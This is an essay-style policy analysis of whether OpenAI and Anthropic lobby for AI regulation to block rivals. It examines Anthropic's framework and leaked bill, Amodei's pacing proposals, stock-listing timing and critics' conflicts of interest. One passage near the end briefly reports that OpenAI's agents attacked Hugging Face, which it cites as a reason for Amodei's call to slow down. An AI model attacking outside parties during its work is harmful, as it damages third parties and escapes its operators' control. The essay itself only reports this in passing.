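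OpenAI reversed its position on licensing within two years. Its lobbying looks more like that of a company that wants to avoid restrictions on itself than one that fears its models or wants to shut out rivals. Either of those motives should have made licensing more attractive by 2025, when its models were more capable and it was far larger and better able to afford a licence.

OpenAI's stance on Chinese models is a partial exception. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI wrote to the White House describing DeepSeek as state-controlled and suggesting bans on Chinese-made models in the United States and allied countries, citing privacy and security. Such a ban would have removed OpenAI's cheapest serious competition from its best markets. In the same letter, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws.

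In June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI had worked out preemption, the overriding of state law, far more fully than how to measure danger or who would assess it. This emphasis isn't obviously an attempt to shut out rivals. Fifty different state laws would be hardest on small companies, which can't afford the lawyers to deal with them all, so a lab that wanted to burden start-ups might prefer to leave those laws in place.

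AI companies and people linked to them have also funded opposing sides of the political fight over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that prefers a light national law to state laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has funded groups that oppose stricter state rules.

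If regulation reliably protected the big labs from rivals, we would expect more of this money to support it. Anthropic's donation is consistent with a wish to shut out rivals, but also with a safety motive. Brockman's contribution is consistent with neither, unless he expected the national law to favour OpenAI.

### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much stronger rules. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards.

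Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports, hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review, and secure their whole development environment. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

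Sacks objected to the computing threshold when a draft bill based on the framework appeared in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as asking whether 10²⁵ FLOPs was still the frontier, and warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On the same assumptions as before, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. Plenty of start-ups can afford that, so Sacks would be right if the computing threshold were the only condition. But the framework would exempt a start-up below both of its financial limits, however large its model.

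Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them. They may be right, because a fast-growing company has to prepare before its revenue reaches the threshold, and its large customers may demand the same paperwork anyway. Still, a lab that wanted to burden small competitors would be unlikely to propose exempting them.

One proposal in the framework would plainly benefit Anthropic commercially. It would give developers channels for reporting distillation attacks to a government agency, which would help Anthropic act against companies that copy Claude. Anthropic also has a safety reason for stopping distillation, but a lab without any safety concerns would have asked for the same thing.

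The leaked bill is better evidence than the framework because Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and did not expect the public to see it. Politico published it on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

Both bills require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the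 model available. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthropic's draft bill is close to the opposite of a barrier to rivals. Self-certified evaluators would compete to offer cheap, undemanding audits, which a start-up could afford as easily as Anthropic. A lab trying to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted licensed evaluators and a powerful regulator. The draft would mainly have protected Anthropic from the government, which had suspended the company's best model four months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wrote that it looked like Anthropic had put its business interests first. So the bill weakens the charge that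 Anthropic wants regulation to shut out rivals, but strengthens the suspicion that commercial interests shaped its policy.

*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company on the defensive, and within days Anthropic promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the wording on state law would change. He defended the role of the courts as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse after the suspension of Fable, but that fear explains the role of the courts better than it explains why evaluators could certify themselves.

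Preemption alone is a poor sign of bad faith, because the FRONTIER Act also includes broad preemption. The Institute for Law & AI called an earlier draft of the act the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

### The pacing proposals of September and November 2026

Amodei's two essays go well beyond the bill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier lab host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he turned these proposals into five principles for US legislation (Amodei, 2026). He still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

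| Proposal | Who pays | Whose secrecy shrinks | What happens to the leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Mostly labs that publish little now | Every covered lab's, on risks more than methods | Little |
| Testing and auditing | Covered labs, with the smallest paying the largest share of revenue | Every covered lab's, towards its auditors | Little, unless tests delay one lab more than another |
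| Embedded evaluators | The lab that hosts them | The host's, including how it trains models | Little |
| Speed limit on AI that builds AI | Most of all, the lab whose AI is best at research | Little, beyond what enforcement needs | It holds against covered rivals and shrinks against others |
| Pacing the frontier, including power to block risky training | Labs planning the largest training runs | Their plans, towards the government | It may freeze |
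| Agreement with China, while keeping export controls on chips | Chinese labs and companies that sell them chips | Depends on how governments verify it | US labs keep their lead over Chinese ones |

The call for embedded evaluators is the hardest to explain as an attempt to shut out rivals. These evaluators would see far more of a lab's secrets than any law now requires, and Anthropic agreed to host them before any other lab had to. It has since begun working with them. But the public would still learn only what the evaluators were free to publish. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the review of its risk report.

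The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that evaluators would change much. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a fair criticism of the September commitment, but in November Amodei proposed writing evaluators into law, which could add penalties.

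Of the proposals, the speed limit could most plausibly preserve a lab's lead. It would make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose the leader is 90 days ahead and each new generation requires a 75-day wait. If the law binds both labs, each loses 75 days per generation and the leader stays 90 days ahead. If it binds only the leader, the lead falls to 15 days after one generation, and the rival is ahead after two.

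Whether a lab gains from freezing its lead depends on what would have happened otherwise. It would gain if it expected to be overtaken. But if AI speeds up AI research, the lab with the best model should improve fastest and its lead should grow, so a freeze would hurt it. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning, and Amodei evidently thinks AI is already accelerating the work, so on his own beliefs the speed limit would reduce the lead his company could expect. Still, a company that is narrowly ahead and uncertain of staying there may prefer a safe small lead to a gamble on a large one.

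The answer also depends on who escapes the rule. Chinese labs wouldn't obey an American speed limit, so it would protect US companies only if combined with measures against those labs. With no barrier against foreign or open models, it would be very poor protection from competition. Amodei wants to keep export controls, and Olson notes that attempts to control AI could lead to restrictions on Chinese models in the United States. If a speed limit is combined with such measures, Gurley and Sacks have a strong case.

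Amodei was open about the commercial side, writing in September that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic can read this as an admission that the plan protects incumbents. But Amodei also had to persuade rival companies and a government that fears China, and they would have rejected a plan that made them give up their lead.

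Competitors could even profit from slowing down together. Two labs that each spend an extra $20 billion on racing and end up with the same share of the market would both be $20 billion better off if neither had raced. American competition law treats agreements between rivals to limit output with suspicion for this reason, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. The labs would save this money whether they slowed down out of concern for safety or to increase their profits.

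Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait inside the company. Rivals don't have to wait, so Anthropic loses a little of its lead and can't shut anybody out. This is good evidence that it doesn't want regulation only to keep rivals out, though two weeks is much less than Amodei wants the law to require. A rule that only the lab with the strongest model has to wait would be a more convincing offer. Anthropic could propose it now, while it has a good chance of being that lab.

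Other labs' support is hard to interpret. Olson reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) and Google endorsed a potential pause in September, shortly after OpenAI's own partial training pause. All four would benefit from a pause that preserved their lead, but they might also have endorsed it out of fear. By contrast, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the November proposals outside Anthropic. If the principles clearly favored established labs, one would expect the others to accept them more quickly.

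### Stock-market listings and Chinese competition

The warnings came at a convenient time. When Amodei published the first essay, on 12 September, Olson expected Anthropic to file within days for a listing that would value it at $2 trillion. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. OpenAI was also preparing to list. The earlier policy framework had also appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, fighting the Pentagon in court and watching Congress negotiate over state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called that timing deliberate.

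Meanwhile, Chinese open-weight models were winning American customers. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) directly links this competition to the big US labs' warnings of danger, which came just as cheaper Chinese models eroded the labs' commercial edge.

Labs might also gain by steering debate toward future catastrophes, because rules against these are easier for them to accept than rules about surveillance or data centres. In an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of threats to humanity's existence draws attention away from present harms such as the use of AI in war.

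Anthropic usually replies that it has called for regulation for years, and the record supports this. Amodei worked on AI's risks from 2016, before Anthropic existed, and asked the Senate for rules in July 2023. Both predate DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 and the listing, which came later. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports, although a freeze would have saved Anthropic trouble.

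These dates are better evidence that Amodei's general concern is sincere than that his call to slow down is, because the call was new. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both reasons were real, and METR's estimate for Anthropic supports the first. But the new evidence of danger, the listing and the Chinese competition all arrived within about a year, so the timing fits either a sincere or a commercial motive.

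A slowdown also threatens the labs' share prices. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the four companies endorsed a possible pause. A simple formula for valuing a steadily growing company shows what is at stake:

value = next year's profit ÷ (return investors require − growth rate)

If investors require 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 7%, the company is worth about 33 times next year's profit. If a slowdown cuts expected growth to 6%, its value falls by a quarter, to 25 times. To offset that, the slowdown would have to raise profits by a third, through weaker competition or lower spending on training. That is possible, but a lab about to sell shares would be gambling heavily on a law that Congress might never pass. A lab that wanted only a high share price could have warned of danger in general terms without calling for a slowdown.

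Karpf observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay the listing. A delay would not have directly made any model safer. But a listed company answers to many more shareholders, and Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, so not delaying does count against him. His conduct after the listing will be more informative, because a share-selling motive becomes much less likely if he keeps pressing for a speed limit that would hurt Anthropic's public shareholders.

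The second essay appeared on 30 November, a few weeks after Democrats won control of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the change could revive stalled legislation. Anyone who wanted to influence the coming law, whatever their motive, would have published around then.

### Who profits from light regulation

The critics have money at stake too. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks held at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest. Gurley made his career by backing young companies against established ones. With these interests, both men could sincerely worry more about a threat to start-ups than about a threat from AI.

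Olson names Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the business leaders who have embraced open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs AI, so it gains when many companies run their own models and loses when governments limit training or exports. Parekh says Huang and Amodei have been on opposite sides over China and open source all year. Microsoft has mixed interests, because it rents out computers on which customers can run open models but also owns a large share of OpenAI and would benefit if OpenAI were protected from competitors.

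Meta's history suggests that advocates of openness can have commercial motives too. It opposed SB 1047 while it was giving its models away, then kept Muse Spark's weights private after its strategy changed. The Trump administration also has an interest in the industry. AI has driven much of recent American growth, and the Associated Press reports that the president has struck deals tying the economy more closely to the industry's success. He has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax.

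The tests for labs also work on critics, with little change. A critic who objects only to costs for start-ups should accept strict rules for the four or five largest labs. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. If he opposes those ideas even with a high threshold, start-ups were not his main concern. A sincere advocate of open weights should support a rule that lets developers publish any model that passes an independent test, and accept that some models will fail.

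Critics' interests don't make their arguments wrong. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs and no financial limits would apply to small companies, regardless of what Sacks owns. And the objections to Anthropic's leaked bill came largely from safety advocates such as Calvin, who wanted stronger rules for the company and were not selling a cheaper model.
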